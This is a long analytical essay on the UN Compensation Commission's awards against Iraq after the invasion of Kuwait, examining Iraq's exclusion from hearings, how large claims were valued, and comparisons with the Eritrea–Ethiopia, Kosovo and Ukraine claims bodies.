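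The International Court of Justice had twice dealt with how to set the amount of compensation once a state was found liable. In 1949 it decided that Albania had to compensate Britain for two warships damaged by mines in the Corfu Channel. Albania argued that it had agreed to let the Court decide only whether it owed compensation, not how much. The Court disagreed, because that would have left part of the dispute unsettled. Albania refused to take part in the next stage, so the Court appointed naval experts to check the British figures and then awarded nearly £844,000. In 1980, in the case over the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, the Court held that Iran owed reparation and that the Court itself would settle the form and amount if the two governments failed to agree.

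Graefrath calls the Tehran judgment "a perfect analogy" for Iraq's position. It partly supports him, since the Court gave the two governments a chance to negotiate first. But Iran could not have blocked a decision by refusing to agree, and Albania failed to block one, so a liable state may have to let someone else set the amount it owes. Both countries, however, were parties to their cases and had the right to see the other side's evidence and answer it. Albania gave up that chance, as Iraq did in some of the Commission's hearings, but in most of the Commission's cases Iraq was never given one.

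The Security Council also did not act as though it needed Iraq's consent. The UN Secretary-General wrote in 1991 that the Council had not envisaged using Iraq's frozen assets abroad to finance the fund, but the next year the Council ordered governments to hand over frozen Iraqi oil money without asking Iraq to agree. It had already warned in Resolution 692 that it intended to keep or reimpose the ban on Iraqi oil if the Governing Council reported that Iraq was disobeying its decisions. A scheme enforced this way rests on the Council's authority, and Iraq's signature adds little to it. Nor does the signature show that Iraq gave up a right to be heard, because nobody had written the procedure when Iraq signed.

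### Accuracy, dignity and the public interest

Legal texts leave room for argument about what the Council owed Iraq. Hovell (2016), in *Due process in the United Nations*, thinks lawyers have relied too much on the traditional sources of international law and should ask what due process is for. Her first reason for due process is accuracy. Her second, which she calls dignitarian, is that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, even if the outcome stays the same. Her third is the public interest, including the institution's authority, which suffers when outsiders believe the institution acts unfairly.

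She applied these reasons to sanctions on individuals and to the cholera outbreak that began after UN peacekeepers arrived in Haiti. In both cases, those affected were people or private organisations. Gordon extends all three reasons to the Commission, but they don't all apply equally well to a state.

The need for accuracy justifies hearing a state as readily as an individual, because either may hold evidence that the decision-maker lacks. Iraq's population had the same interest in correct awards as its government, since the money came from the country's oil revenue. But accuracy gives Iraq no claim to a hearing where it had nothing useful to add, as with most of the fixed payments to refugees.

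Dignity is harder to apply to a state, which is not a person whose life a tribunal might treat as unimportant. The nearest principle in the Charter is the sovereign equality of states, but Chapter VII exists partly so that the Council can override a state's wishes. The argument from dignity fits ordinary Iraqis much better, because they hadn't chosen the invasion and the deductions from oil revenue affected their food, water and electricity.

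A hearing for Iraq, though, would have meant a hearing for Saddam Hussein's lawyers, and his government's interests often differed from those of the people it ruled. If the aim was to respect the population, it would have made more sense to hear from someone on its behalf, perhaps UNICEF or another UN agency working in the country, about how much to deduct each year. That decision affected families in Basra far more directly than the valuation of one company's cranes. Still, the total determined how long Iraqis would go on paying, and only their government had the records to challenge it, so they had to rely on that government even though it represented them badly.

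The claimants' dignity also matters. A woman assaulted by Iraqi soldiers could reasonably object to having the Iraqi government's lawyers question her about it, but an oil company could not object on that ground.

The evidence on the public interest is mixed. Iraq eventually paid every award, and most of the money came after Saddam Hussein had fallen. In February 2022, the Security Council ended the Commission's mandate and confirmed that the claims process was complete and final, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. Excluding Iraq evidently did not stop the Commission from finishing its work. But later Iraqi governments were also bound by Council resolutions, so we can't infer from the payments whether they thought the awards were fair. The exclusion may still harm the UN if it makes another state reluctant to accept a claims commission.

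### People and companies on the sanctions lists

Antonios Tzanakopoulos, an international lawyer, doubted that the UN needed Hovell's theory. In his reply to her, *Theorizing or Negotiating the Law* (2016), he found her contrast between the three approaches somewhat stylised. He thought people under UN sanctions had already gained fairly robust protections by suing in national and regional courts.

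The most famous of them was Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In 2001 a Security Council committee put him on its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden. The European Union froze his assets, as the Council required, without telling him what the evidence was. A lower EU court ruled in 2005 that it could hardly review a measure the Council had ordered. In 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that an EU regulation had to respect fundamental rights even when it carried out a UN resolution, and that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard and to effective judicial review. A Swedish foundation, Al Barakaat, won in the same judgment.

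The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and put him back on its own list. He sued again. In its final judgment in 2013, the Court accepted that the authorities might have to keep some evidence from him for security reasons. In that case, they could give him a summary, and judges could look at the secret material. But at least one of the reasons needed adequate evidence, and the Court found that none had it. The UN had taken him off its list in 2012.

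A Swiss case is closer to the Commission's subject. According to the Security Council's sanctions committee, Khalaf Al-Dulimi had managed money for Saddam Hussein's secret services. In Resolution 1483 of 2003, which also cut Iraq's payments to the Compensation Fund to 5 per cent, the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of senior members of the old regime and send them to a development fund for Iraq. Switzerland moved to confiscate assets belonging to Al-Dulimi and a Panamanian company he ran. The Swiss Federal Court checked that their names were on the list and said it could not review the listings any further. In *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held by fifteen votes to two that, because the resolution did not expressly forbid courts to review the listings, the Swiss judges should at least have made sure that the listings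 were not arbitrary.

The Security Council also changed its own procedure. In December 2009, while Kadi's second case was under way, it created an Ombudsperson to examine requests to be removed from the al-Qaeda list. At first the Ombudsperson could only gather information and report. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after sixty days unless the whole sanctions committee agrees to keep the name or a member refers the matter to the Security Council. This is still well short of a court, because the Council can have the last word, but it gives listed people a chance to answer the case against them before someone independent of the governments that made the list.

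### Why these protections did not cover Iraq

These protections came too late for Iraq, since the panels had finished their work by 2005 and the European Court of Justice did not rule for Kadi until 2008. They would not have covered Iraq even if they had existed earlier.

The European courts reviewed the measures the European Union and Switzerland took to carry out the Council's orders. They could not strike down a resolution or instruct a UN body. The European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the UN, which has not joined it. Individuals, companies and other private groups can complain under the Convention that a government has violated their rights, but a foreign state cannot complain that its own right to a fair hearing was violated.

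EU law has become a little more open to legal challenges by states. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled that Venezuela could challenge EU sanctions in court. Venezuela lost its case in 2023. The EU's General Court rejected its argument that the EU should have heard it before imposing the sanctions, because they were general measures and formed part of the EU's foreign policy. An award in favour of a named company for a stated sum is a more individual decision than an export ban. A state might therefore have a better argument for a hearing before a claims body than Venezuela had, but the ruling applies only to acts of the EU.

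The Ombudsperson's powers are even narrower. They cover only the people and organisations on one sanctions list and do not extend to debts between states.

Iraq also had nowhere to bring a case against the Commission. The UN Secretary-General had placed the Compensation Fund under the UN's immunities, which protect the organisation from lawsuits in national courts. Only states can be parties to contentious cases at the International Court of Justice, so Iraq could not sue the UN there. The General Assembly could have asked the Court for an advisory opinion, as it had in 1953 over the dismissed American staff, but it never did.

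The European rulings therefore support Iraq's case only by analogy. The analogy is reasonably good on what fairness requires, because judges insisted that even terrorism suspects get reasons, a chance to answer and some independent check of the evidence. It is weaker on who can demand these things, because the courts based them on rights that belong to people and private organisations. The better basis for Iraq's claim is the Council's duty under the Charter to settle disputes justly, together with the need to get the amounts right. On that basis, the Council owed Iraq a real chance to answer the large claims, though no court could have made it provide one.

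## Did Iraq's absence change the awards?

A hearing would have helped Iraq most if it had corrected the amounts Iraq owed. If the panels got those amounts right without Iraq's help, its exclusion was still unfair but did not cost it any money. Nobody can decide the claims again with Iraq participating fully, so the evidence is indirect, and the best of it comes from a few very large claims that Iraq did answer.

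### How much the panels cut

Claimants received about 15 per cent of what they asked for, which defenders of the Commission can cite as a sign that it checked claims carefully. In the table below, the figures for each category come from McGovern, and the totals in the last row come from the UN Compensation Commission.

| Category | Claimed | Awarded | Share of the money | Share of claims that succeeded |
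|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.5 billion | $3.15 billion | 90% | 92% |
| B | $20.1 million | $13.4 million | 67% | 69% |
| C | $11.5 billion | $5.2 billion | 45% | 39% |
| D | $16.5 billion | $3.3 billion | 20% | 75% |
| E | $78.7 billion | $26.3 billion | 33% | 62% |
| E/F | $6.15 billion | $311 million | 5% | 46% |
| F | $236.1 billion | $14 billion | 6% | 73% |
| All | $352.5 billion | $52.4 billion | 15% | 57% |

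In categories D and F, about three quarters of the claims succeeded, but the claimants received only a small part of the money they asked for. The panels usually accepted that these claimants had lost something and then cut the amount, and a respondent's evidence can help establish how much a claimant lost. In category A, the Governing Council had fixed the sums, so nobody could inflate them, and the high rate there doesn't mean that the panel was careless.

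A few very large claims lower the overall award rate. The Kuwait Investment Authority, which manages the country's savings for future generations, claimed $86.7 billion for lost investment income and the cost of borrowing. The Governing Council rejected most of this on 26 June 2003, according to MEES's *UNCC Rejects Kuwait's $87Bn Claim But Approves $2.3Bn Compensation Payment* (2003). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn put the Authority's award at $1.5 billion. Environmental claimants sought about $85 billion and were awarded $5.26 billion. Without the Authority's claim and the environmental claims, the overall rate rises from 15 per cent to 25 per cent.

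One claimant raised the overall award rate for companies. Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, the state oil company, received about $15.9 billion of the $21.6 billion it claimed. The other companies received only about 18 per cent of what they claimed.

Low award rates show that the panels didn't simply believe claimants, but not that they awarded the right amounts. Suppose a company lost $1 million, claimed $10 million and received $3 million. The panel would have cut the claim by 70 per cent and still paid three times the loss. If an honest company lost $10 million, claimed $10 million and received $9 million, the panel would seem to have treated it more leniently, even though it received less than it lost. The panels also refused some losses because the rules excluded them, such as those caused by the trade embargo on Iraq. These refusals lower the rate but aren't evidence of whether the panels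 valued the remaining losses accurately.

Some of the deepest cuts came in claims that Iraq had answered. The panel's report on Kuwait's financing losses (UN Compensation Commission, 2003) has almost 200 paragraphs on Kuwait's and Iraq's submissions and the panel's findings on them. Iraq also took part in the environmental claims, though its role was limited at first. The Investment Authority's claim and the environmental claims together account for $165 billion of the $300 billion that the panels cut.

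Defenders therefore can't use the overall rate to show how well the panels checked claims without an opponent. Critics also can't credit Iraq with the whole $165 billion, because any competent accountant would have questioned a claim for $86.7 billion in financing losses after a seven-month occupation.

### Fighting the oil-well fires

In 1996 Iraq answered Kuwait Oil Company's claim for the cost of putting out the oil fires. According to the company, Iraqi forces had blown up 798 of Kuwait's 914 working wellheads, and 603 of them were on fire when the Iraqis withdrew. The company brought in about 27 firefighting teams from ten countries.

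Iraq argued that allied bombing had broken the causal link between the invasion and the damage. Better preparation would not have won this argument, because Decision 7 made Iraq liable for damage caused by either side. The UN Compensation Commission's panel also found that even the evidence Iraq relied on was consistent with Iraqi explosives having caused most of the fires.

Iraq had more to gain from disputing the costs. It challenged the company's documents and the credibility of its witnesses, and raised financial and technical objections. The panel then awarded $610 million of the $951 million claimed. It moved $338 million of the difference, mostly equipment costs, to Kuwait Oil's other claims, so the actual cut was small. UN Compensation Commission (1999), a later report on those other claims, has a section on the same well-control costs.

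The panel refused outright only about $3.1 million, or 0.3 per cent. Most of this was pay for Kuwait Oil's own firefighters, whom the company would apparently have had to pay even without an invasion. In its summary, the panel cited the company's failure to explain the payments as a reason and did not credit Iraq with the point. Alford (1998), in *International Decisions*, noted that the panel allowed even extraordinary expenses as reasonable because Kuwait had taken sensible steps to limit them. That made it harder for Iraq to win by showing that Kuwait had paid foreign firefighters a great deal.

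Iraq may have achieved so little because the bills were genuine. The panel found that the company had used competitive tenders and checked its contractors' spending. But the case is a poor test of what a well-prepared respondent could do, because many of the invoices were in Kuwait and only the Commission's own team went there to examine them.

### How Kuwait Petroleum calculated its loss

Kuwait Petroleum's main claim was for $14.97 billion in lost production and sales. The calculation is in the UN Compensation Commission's *Rapport et recommandations du Comité de commissaires concernant la quatrième tranche* (2000).

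At the time of the invasion, Kuwait had a quota of 1.5 million barrels a day from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Over the 852 days to the end of November 1992, that comes to 1,278 million barrels. The company subtracted 107 million barrels for the part of the quota that a Japanese firm, Arabian Oil, would have used, and 332 million that it had produced itself. This left 839 million barrels that it said it would also have produced if Iraq had not invaded.

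Kuwait Petroleum then had to price its lost sales. The invasion had driven oil prices up, and the company accepted that it should not profit from this. For the six months of unusually high prices, it used an estimate of what oil would have cost without the invasion, about $13.90 a barrel for its own crude. For later months it used market prices or the prices it had actually charged. Including refined products and gas, the lost revenue came to $17.35 billion, from which the company subtracted $2.37 billion for costs it had saved.

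At first the company filed almost no financial records to support its claim. The panel spent more than a year collecting evidence with the help of accountants, petroleum engineers and economists. It also sent the company's documents to Iraq and invited Iraq to comment.

### What Iraq argued and what the panel cut

Iraq asked the panel to demand proper accounts and verify the production figures, and the panel did both. Iraq also argued that lost profits were too indirect to compensate and that Kuwait had increased its losses by repairing the oilfields badly. The panel had already rejected those arguments in an earlier case. Iraq's three remaining objections were to the amount.

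Iraq argued that $13.90 a barrel was too high because some OPEC members were pumping more than their quotas allowed, so prices would have fallen without the war. The panel and its consultants studied forecasts from before the invasion and concluded that demand would have grown enough to keep prices from falling. The price they were judging was hypothetical, and a small mistake would have been expensive. Kuwait would have produced roughly 250 million barrels in those six months, so each dollar off the price would have cut the award by some $250 million.

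Iraq also said that Kuwait Petroleum's foreign operations had profited from the high prices. The panel asked for their accounts and found no such profits. During the occupation, these offices had mainly collected old debts.

In the argument with the most money at stake, Iraq said that the UN embargo on its oil had let Kuwait sell more oil after the war, and that this gain should be deducted from Kuwait's loss. The panel agreed to consider deducting any such gain. Kuwait's output had risen from 1.8 million barrels a day in 1989 to 2.03 million in 1994. But its average share of OPEC's production from 1991 to 1998 was no higher than before the invasion, so the panel deducted nothing.

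The panel allowed $14.75 billion, or 98.5 per cent of the claim. Its biggest cut was for 47 million barrels that Kuwait Petroleum said it would have sent abroad for refining but could not document. The panel also found that the company had underestimated Arabian Oil's share by 4 million barrels. Iraq deserves a little credit for that correction because it had asked for a check of the production figures. Its three objections to the amount did not reduce the award.

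Iraq might have found more to question in the $2.02 billion of refining costs that the company said it had saved. The figure came from a report by its sister company, Kuwait National Petroleum, which had filed its own claim. The panel's consultants checked that the numbers matched the supporting papers, but nobody had yet verified the sister company's claim. The panel said it would make any necessary correction in that claim.

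Kuwait Petroleum claimed another $6.64 billion for 417 million barrels of burned or spilled oil, and the accompanying gas, that it had not counted in its main claim. The explosions had destroyed the wells' flow meters, so five engineering firms estimated the loss with computer models of the oilfields. The panel appears to have allowed only about $1.15 billion (the difference between the $15.9 billion total and the award for lost sales), so it did not simply accept the estimate from the company's experts.

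### Could the award have been $12 billion too high?

The September 2000 compromise lowered Iraq's payments to the Compensation Fund but left the $15.9 billion award unchanged, according to MEES's *Security Council Endorses KPC Claims Against Iraq* (2000).

A few months later, Stauffer (2001) attacked the amount in *Critical Review of UNCC Award For Lost Production And Lost Reserves*. He was a consultant who had taught energy economics at Harvard and Georgetown and worked on many large oil arbitrations. According to Gordon, he thought the award overstated Kuwait's loss by at least $12 billion, but she does not give his calculation.

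Loftis (2001) defended the award that August in the same oil-industry weekly, in *When $15.9Bn Is About What You'd Expect*. He had led the Secretariat team that presented the claim to the panel, so he knew the calculation from the inside but was also defending his own work.

If Stauffer was right, Kuwait lost at most $3.9 billion. Lower oil prices alone could not plausibly bring the figure down that far. The panel accepted that Kuwait had lost the production of 835 million barrels and awarded about $17.70 for each, after costs. To reach $3.9 billion, it would have had to award less than $5 a barrel, and nothing for the oil that had burned or spilled.

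A reduction of that size is possible only if Kuwait later made up most of the missing sales. A country that can't pump oil for two years can normally pump it later, so it loses the use of the money for a time but not the whole price. Kuwait Petroleum made no allowance for this, saying that the fires and spills had destroyed the oil it would otherwise have sold. The panel agreed that they had destroyed more than 835 million barrels. But Kuwait had enough oil left for many decades, so it could still have made up the missing sales if the embargo on Iraq let it sell more each year than it otherwise would have.

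If the whole increase in Kuwait's output between 1989 and 1994 was due to Iraq's absence, about 84 million barrels a year, Kuwait would have needed ten years to make up 835 million barrels. If it sold the missing oil an average of six years late, the delay would have cost it about a quarter of the oil's value at 5 per cent interest, or $3.75 billion. That is close to what Stauffer's figure leaves.

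This assumption is very generous to Iraq, because world demand was growing and Kuwait would probably have raised its output anyway. But the panel's reason for deducting nothing is also questionable. Its average for 1991 to 1998 seems to include 1991 and 1992, when Kuwait's wells were on fire or under repair much of the time. Those years would have pulled down the average and could have hidden a gain in later years.

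An economist working for Iraq might well have raised this problem. But the panel's account of its procedure does not mention any stage at which Iraq could comment on the consultants' analysis. Iraq's delegation also wasted its chance to speak at the oral hearing in December 1999 by talking about matters outside the panel's powers. An overstatement of $12 billion is unlikely, but even a much smaller mistake on this point could have cost Iraq a billion dollars or more.

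### Iraq's list of double payments

In June 2001, Iraq complained to the Security Council about 575 double payments, a complaint that is hard to assess without knowing who received them. They would make up fewer than one in 2,500 of the successful claims. The extra cost would be about $2 million if they were all fixed payments for departure, which averaged about $3,700, but close to $1.5 billion if they were ordinary company awards, which averaged about $2.6 million excluding Kuwait Petroleum's $15.9 billion.

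Gordon, who reports the allegation, doesn't explain how Iraq arrived at the number. Iraq would have struggled to find many duplicates among individual claimants because it didn't have their names. It could have compared company awards more easily, since the published reports left out only individuals' names and other confidential details.

In UN Compensation Commission (2000), a decision awarding $284 million on 20 Kuwaiti claims, the Governing Council also corrected three earlier awards. The corrections show that errors could get past the panels' checks and the Council's approval. But they may have fixed only typing or arithmetic mistakes, so they aren't evidence that the Commission had paid anyone twice.

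The number 575 is therefore only Iraq's allegation. The Commission could check it much more easily than Iraq could, because it had all the claimants' names. If Iraq had received even a list of claim numbers with coded identities, it could have pointed to suspicious pairs and asked the Secretariat to compare the files.

### The environmental claims before and after

The environmental claims come closest to an experiment, because the same panel decided all five instalments while Iraq's participation grew. De Silva reports that Iraq influenced the results of the last three instalments but not the first two. By then Iraq had money for lawyers and experts and could see far more of the claimants' evidence.

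De Silva says Iraq's participation led the panel to reduce some awards and change some of the plans for restoring damaged land and coast. He describes two ways this happened. When some claimants tried to increase the amounts they wanted while the panel was considering their claims, Iraq objected on legal grounds, and the panel upheld some of its objections. Iraq's experts also challenged the science behind some claims, and the panel ruled against the claimants where its own consultants agreed with Iraq.

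But the claims changed as well. UN Compensation Commission (2004), a later report by the panel, notes that the first instalment had paid for studies of the damage. A panel can check the price of a survey against similar surveys, but pricing a polluted shoreline is much harder. So the panel might have cut the later claims more heavily even if Iraq had said nothing.

The panel also had better information by then, because results from the early studies had begun to arrive. *What can we learn from the UN post-war compensation system*, an article by the British environmental charity CEOBS, stresses how hard it was to value the damage throughout. It says that both Iraq and the Commission demanded precise estimates and clear scientific evidence, and that 94 per cent of the claims were dismissed because of the resulting difficulties and disputes. That percentage matches the share of the claimed money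 that was not awarded. If the Commission was as demanding as Iraq, some of those cuts would have happened anyway.

Politics also changed after the invasion of March 2003. The United States wanted to rebuild Iraq and insisted on reducing Iraq's payments to the Fund. Governments that had wanted Saddam Hussein to pay a large bill had less reason to want his successors to pay one. De Silva does not claim that this shift influenced the panel's figures, but it makes a simple comparison of awards before and after 2003 unreliable. The decision on the Kuwait Investment Authority's claim also came after the invasion.

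Iraq's objections to the increased claims are the best evidence that its participation mattered, because the panel was ruling on points Iraq had raised. The scientific challenges are weaker evidence, since the consultants might have reached the same conclusions on their own. De Silva was a member of the panel's legal team, so he had some reason to think that giving Iraq a larger role had been worthwhile. He is probably right that Iraq's participation lowered some awards, but his 2016 chapter gives no total for the reductions, so we can't tell whether it saved Iraq a few million dollars or several hundred million.

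No panel took a set of similar claims, sent Iraq a randomly chosen half of the files and compared the results, which would have been a cleaner test.

### Would Iraq have paid less in total?

McGovern doubts that Iraq's absence changed the total. His reason, as printed, is that the losses from the invasion "most probably did not exceed" the losses awarded. This seems reversed. If the losses were smaller than the awards, Iraq paid too much, and a hearing might have saved it money. His argument makes more sense if he meant that the awards did not exceed the losses.

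McGovern may well be right about that. The Commission did not pay for losses caused by the embargo, it limited compensation for mental pain, and many people must have lost things they could not prove they had owned. But he offers no estimate of the total losses.

Even the corrected sentence leaves open whether a hearing would have changed the total. Suppose the invasion caused $100 billion in losses and the Commission awarded $52 billion, including $5 billion for losses that never happened. Iraq would have paid less than the full damage, but it could still have saved $5 billion by exposing the false claims. Overpaying an oil company would still be wrong even if the Commission had underpaid a Bangladeshi worker who lost his savings.

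We can roughly estimate how much money Iraq's absence could have affected. About $8.4 billion went to small individual claims, on which Iraq usually had little to say. Another $23 billion or so went to Kuwait Petroleum, the Investment Authority, and the oil-well firefighting and environmental claims, all of which Iraq had at least some chance to answer. The remaining $21 billion or so went to other large claims, and Iraq saw the files for some of those too.

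If Iraq's replies had reduced that $21 billion by 1.5 per cent, the proportion the panel cut from Kuwait Petroleum's main claim, Iraq would have saved about $300 million. A 10 per cent reduction would have saved it $2.1 billion, or 4 per cent of everything it paid. McGovern was therefore probably right that the total would not have been very different, but Iraq's absence is likely to have had some effect on it.

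Much of the money at stake was in a few claims that Iraq could respond to but was poorly equipped to contest. The dispute over Kuwait's later oil sales might alone have been worth more to Iraq than anything it would have saved by receiving thousands of ordinary company files. Yet the Commission paid for Iraq's experts only in the environmental claims, where awards totaled a third of what Kuwait Petroleum received.

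## Can a claims body hear the respondent and still finish? What later programmes did

The governments that wanted to keep Iraq out of the Commission's procedure said they feared delay. The Commission's record is weak evidence on whether they were right, because most panels sent Iraq few files or none. Three later programmes differed in how much say they gave the respondent. Eritrea and Ethiopia answered each other's claims in full, and the UN administration in Kosovo let people who lost a property case appeal to a court. About forty states have designed a claims commission for Ukraine without Russia, which is supposed to pay.

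### Two governments that had to agree

Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 that killed tens of thousands of people. Their peace agreement, signed in Algiers in December 2000, created the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission to decide what each owed the other for violations of international law. Each government appointed two arbitrators, who could not be its own nationals, and the four chose a president. The two governments split the commission's costs.

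*Eritrea's Damages Claims* (2009), one of the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission's two final awards, lists John Crook, who had defended the UN Compensation Commission, among its five arbitrators. He need not have changed his mind about Iraq's exclusion, since he had compared Iraq with earlier defeated states, and neither Eritrea nor Ethiopia had surrendered. Either could have refused to sign the agreement creating the new commission, so neither had to accept a procedure in which only the other side could speak.

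Each government received the other's claims and evidence, replied in writing and argued its case before the arbitrators. The hearings were private. The arbitrators published their awards with reasons, and nobody could appeal them.

Because claims ran both ways, each government also had a reason for restraint. If Ethiopia argued that a few witness statements were enough to prove that Eritrean soldiers had looted a town, Eritrea could rely on the same low standard in its claims about Ethiopian soldiers. Claimants against Iraq, such as Kuwait, had no such reason, because a generous rule on evidence could not cost them money.

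The arbitrators dealt with liability first and damages later. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, they heard the claims about prisoners of war in December 2002 and those about the central front in November 2003. The "home front" claims followed in March 2004 and the rest in April 2005. By the end of 2005 the arbitrators had issued fifteen awards on liability. They held hearings on damages in April 2007 and May 2008, and gave their final awards on 17 August 2009.

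Under the Algiers agreement, the arbitrators were supposed to try to finish within three years of the filing deadline, by December 2004, but they took more than four and a half years longer.

The damages stage is the better comparison with the Commission in Geneva, which also began with liability settled. The stage took three years and eight months for a few dozen claims. The first damages hearing came sixteen months after the last liability award, the second thirteen months later, and the final awards fifteen months after that. The American Society of International Law's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission* mentions further guidance and written arguments during this stage as well as the hearings. The hearings therefore took up little of the time. Most of it went on preparing arguments and writing decisions, and some of that work would have been necessary even if only one side had taken part.

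### States' claims in place of people's

Eritrea and Ethiopia could claim for their nationals as well as for themselves, as the Nuhanovic Foundation notes in its summary of the case. The arbitrators expected many individual claims and at the outset proposed a mass process much like the one for refugees from Kuwait, with fixed amounts of $500 and $1,500 for different categories of people.

The governments hardly used it. They filed nearly everything as state-to-state claims, for wrongs that the other state's soldiers and officials had done to their people. One reason may have been "lack of time and resources", which the published abstract of the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission's award in *Eritrea's Damages Claims (Eritrea/Ethiopia)* (2009) lists just before the state-to-state claims. Two of the poorest countries in the world would have had to collect and check forms from several hundred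 thousand people.

Critics object that the states' claims displaced those of the victims, and the amounts awarded support this. *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission Awards Final Damages* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reports awards of $174,036,520 to Ethiopia and $161,455,000 to Eritrea, plus $2,065,865 for individual Eritrean claimants. Individuals' claims therefore accounted for about 0.6 per cent of the total.

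The rest still compensated for harm to people. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Panel gives Ethiopia, Eritrea damages over war* (2009), the largest part of Eritrea's award was $46 million for property that people had lost when Ethiopia expelled them, and Ethiopia received $45 million for the suffering and lost income of displaced people. But the awards went to the two governments. A shopkeeper expelled from Addis Ababa had no award of her own and depended on the Eritrean treasury to pass on any money. A refugee from Kuwait also had to wait for her government to pay her, but the award had been made on her own claim.

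Ethiopia at one point suggested replacing damages altogether with a mechanism to attract more relief and development money from foreign donors. That might have done more for displaced families than the awards did, because the two sums nearly cancelled out. Eritrea owed Ethiopia a net $10.5 million after eight years of proceedings. (The Mail & Guardian's figure of $12.6 million leaves out the individual Eritrean claimants.)

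Neither government was happy with the awards. Ethiopia thought the gap between them was too small, because the arbitrators had held Eritrea responsible for starting the war. Eritrea said it would respect the ruling. In a Permanent Court of Arbitration press release, the arbitrators acknowledged that each side had probably received much less than it thought it was owed. Neither government is known to have paid the other.

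So Eritrea and Ethiopia had nearly every procedural right that Iraq wanted and probably paid nothing, while Iraq had few of those rights and paid in full. The UN controlled Iraq's oil revenue, but no outside body controlled the Eritrean or Ethiopian budget. A fair hearing may make a respondent more willing to pay, but it secures payment much less reliably than control of the respondent's money does.

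The case shows that a claims body can hear both sides fully and still finish. But the arbitrators finished partly because the governments had combined the losses of a great many people into a few dozen claims. If every displaced person had filed a claim, the arbitrators would have needed the sampling and fixed sums that the Commission in Geneva used.

### Kosovo's occupants and owners

In Kosovo, tens of thousands of people each had a dispute with someone else over a particular house or field. The United Nations began administering the territory in June 1999, after NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia. By then many ethnic Albanians had returned to find their houses burned, and many Serbs and Roma had fled. Other people moved into the houses they left empty.

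The UN mission created a directorate to collect claims to homes and a Housing and Property Claims Commission to decide them. About 29,000 people filed, most of them displaced owners who wanted their homes back. The mission chose two international members and one local member for each panel.

The respondent was usually whoever was living in the house. Staff notified the occupant, who had thirty days to join the case and could then submit documents, such as a contract showing that he had bought it. The panel normally decided from the written submissions, without an oral hearing. The occupant of a flat in Pristina could therefore see who was claiming against him and reply, a right Iraq lacked in most claims worth tens of millions of dollars.

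Either party could ask the housing commission to reconsider a decision because of important new evidence or a serious mistake in applying the rules. No court in Kosovo could review the result. Reconsideration is quick, and people who already know a file can easily correct an oversight. It works less well when they have misread the law, because they have to persuade themselves that they were wrong.

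In 2006 the UN mission replaced this arrangement. UNMIK Regulation 2006/50 gave a new Kosovo Property Agency, with its own claims commission, jurisdiction over farmland and business premises as well as homes. Under the regulation, either party could appeal to the Supreme Court of Kosovo within thirty days on the grounds that the commission had made a serious error of law or that its findings of fact were wrong or incomplete. After Kosovo declared independence in 2008, judges from the European Union's mission sat alongside Kosovar judges on the panel that heard these appeals.

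More than 40,000 people filed with the new agency, and its claims commission had decided nearly all their cases by the middle of the following decade. The right of appeal did not stop the commission from working. It could go on to the next batch of claims while the court dealt with the last one, although people in an appealed case waited longer for a final answer. It is hard to say how many mistakes the appeals corrected without knowing their success rate.

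Kosovo's system also reduced the work of hearing respondents by first asking them whether they objected. Many claims to farmland went unopposed because nobody was using the land or the person using it did not reply. The claims commission could decide these claims in batches from land records and spend its time on the contested ones.

This would have worked less well with Iraq. An occupant in Kosovo had only one property to defend. A government facing two million claims might object to all of them on principle and appeal against every award, at little expense. A body with a single respondent would therefore need some limit that Kosovo did not, such as a minimum sum for appeals or a rule that a respondent who loses a hopeless appeal pays its costs.

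### Ukraine's Register of Damage

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The UN Security Council could not treat Russia as it had treated Iraq, because Russia can veto its resolutions. The General Assembly instead adopted a resolution in November 2022, by 94 votes to 14 with 73 abstentions. In it, the Assembly recognised that Russia must make reparation and recommended a register of the damage. Russia voted against the resolution and called it legally void. Unlike the Security Council, the Assembly could not order Russia to pay or create a commission whose decisions would bind Russia.

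The Register of Damage for Ukraine followed in May 2023. It belongs to the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that had expelled Russia the year before. *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian human rights outlet ZMINA, explains that the Register collects claims and evidence and checks whether they meet its criteria, but does not decide how much anyone should receive. The Register opened the last of its 43 claim categories on 30 September 2026. The categories range from the death of a relative, torture and the loss of a home to damage to businesses and the environment.

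People had submitted 195,000 claims by that date, and the Register had entered more than 65,000 of them, according to UNN's *Международный Реестр ущерба открыл для подачи все 43 категории заявлений* (2026). *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) put the total at 210,000 by 21 November. That is far fewer than the 2.7 million claims against Iraq, but the headline of LB.ua's *Уже подано 200 тисяч заяв а очікуються мільйони* (2026) refers to millions of expected claims.

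Russia takes no part in the Register. This matters less than Iraq's exclusion did, because the Register doesn't award compensation. Collecting evidence early also helps when buildings are being cleared away and witnesses are moving abroad. But a one-sided file will still be one-sided when it reaches a panel several years later. If nobody asks now whether a destroyed warehouse was already derelict, it may be impossible to find out by then.

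### What Russia could see, say and challenge

The next stage is a commission to decide the claims. Its founding treaty, the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025), opened for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025. The treaty covers damage from Russia's wrongful acts in or against Ukraine since 24 February 2022. Under Article 3, the commission is "an administrative body" and must work on the basis that Russia is responsible for the damage caused by those acts. It therefore starts from much the same point as the UN Compensation Commission did, with liability settled and causation and value still to be decided.

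Russia's rights depend on whether it stays outside the convention, becomes an observer or joins. In the table below, the Assembly consists of all member states, and the Council is a group of nine to fifteen members that writes the rules and approves the awards.

| | Outside | Observer | Member |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Russia needs first | Nothing | An invitation from the Assembly | A declaration accepting responsibility, the awards and the costs |
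| In the Assembly | No place | May speak and submit written statements | One vote |
| In the Council | No place | No right to attend | May state its position, but has no vote on awards |
| Claim files | No right to see them | No right to see them | Depends on rules not yet written |
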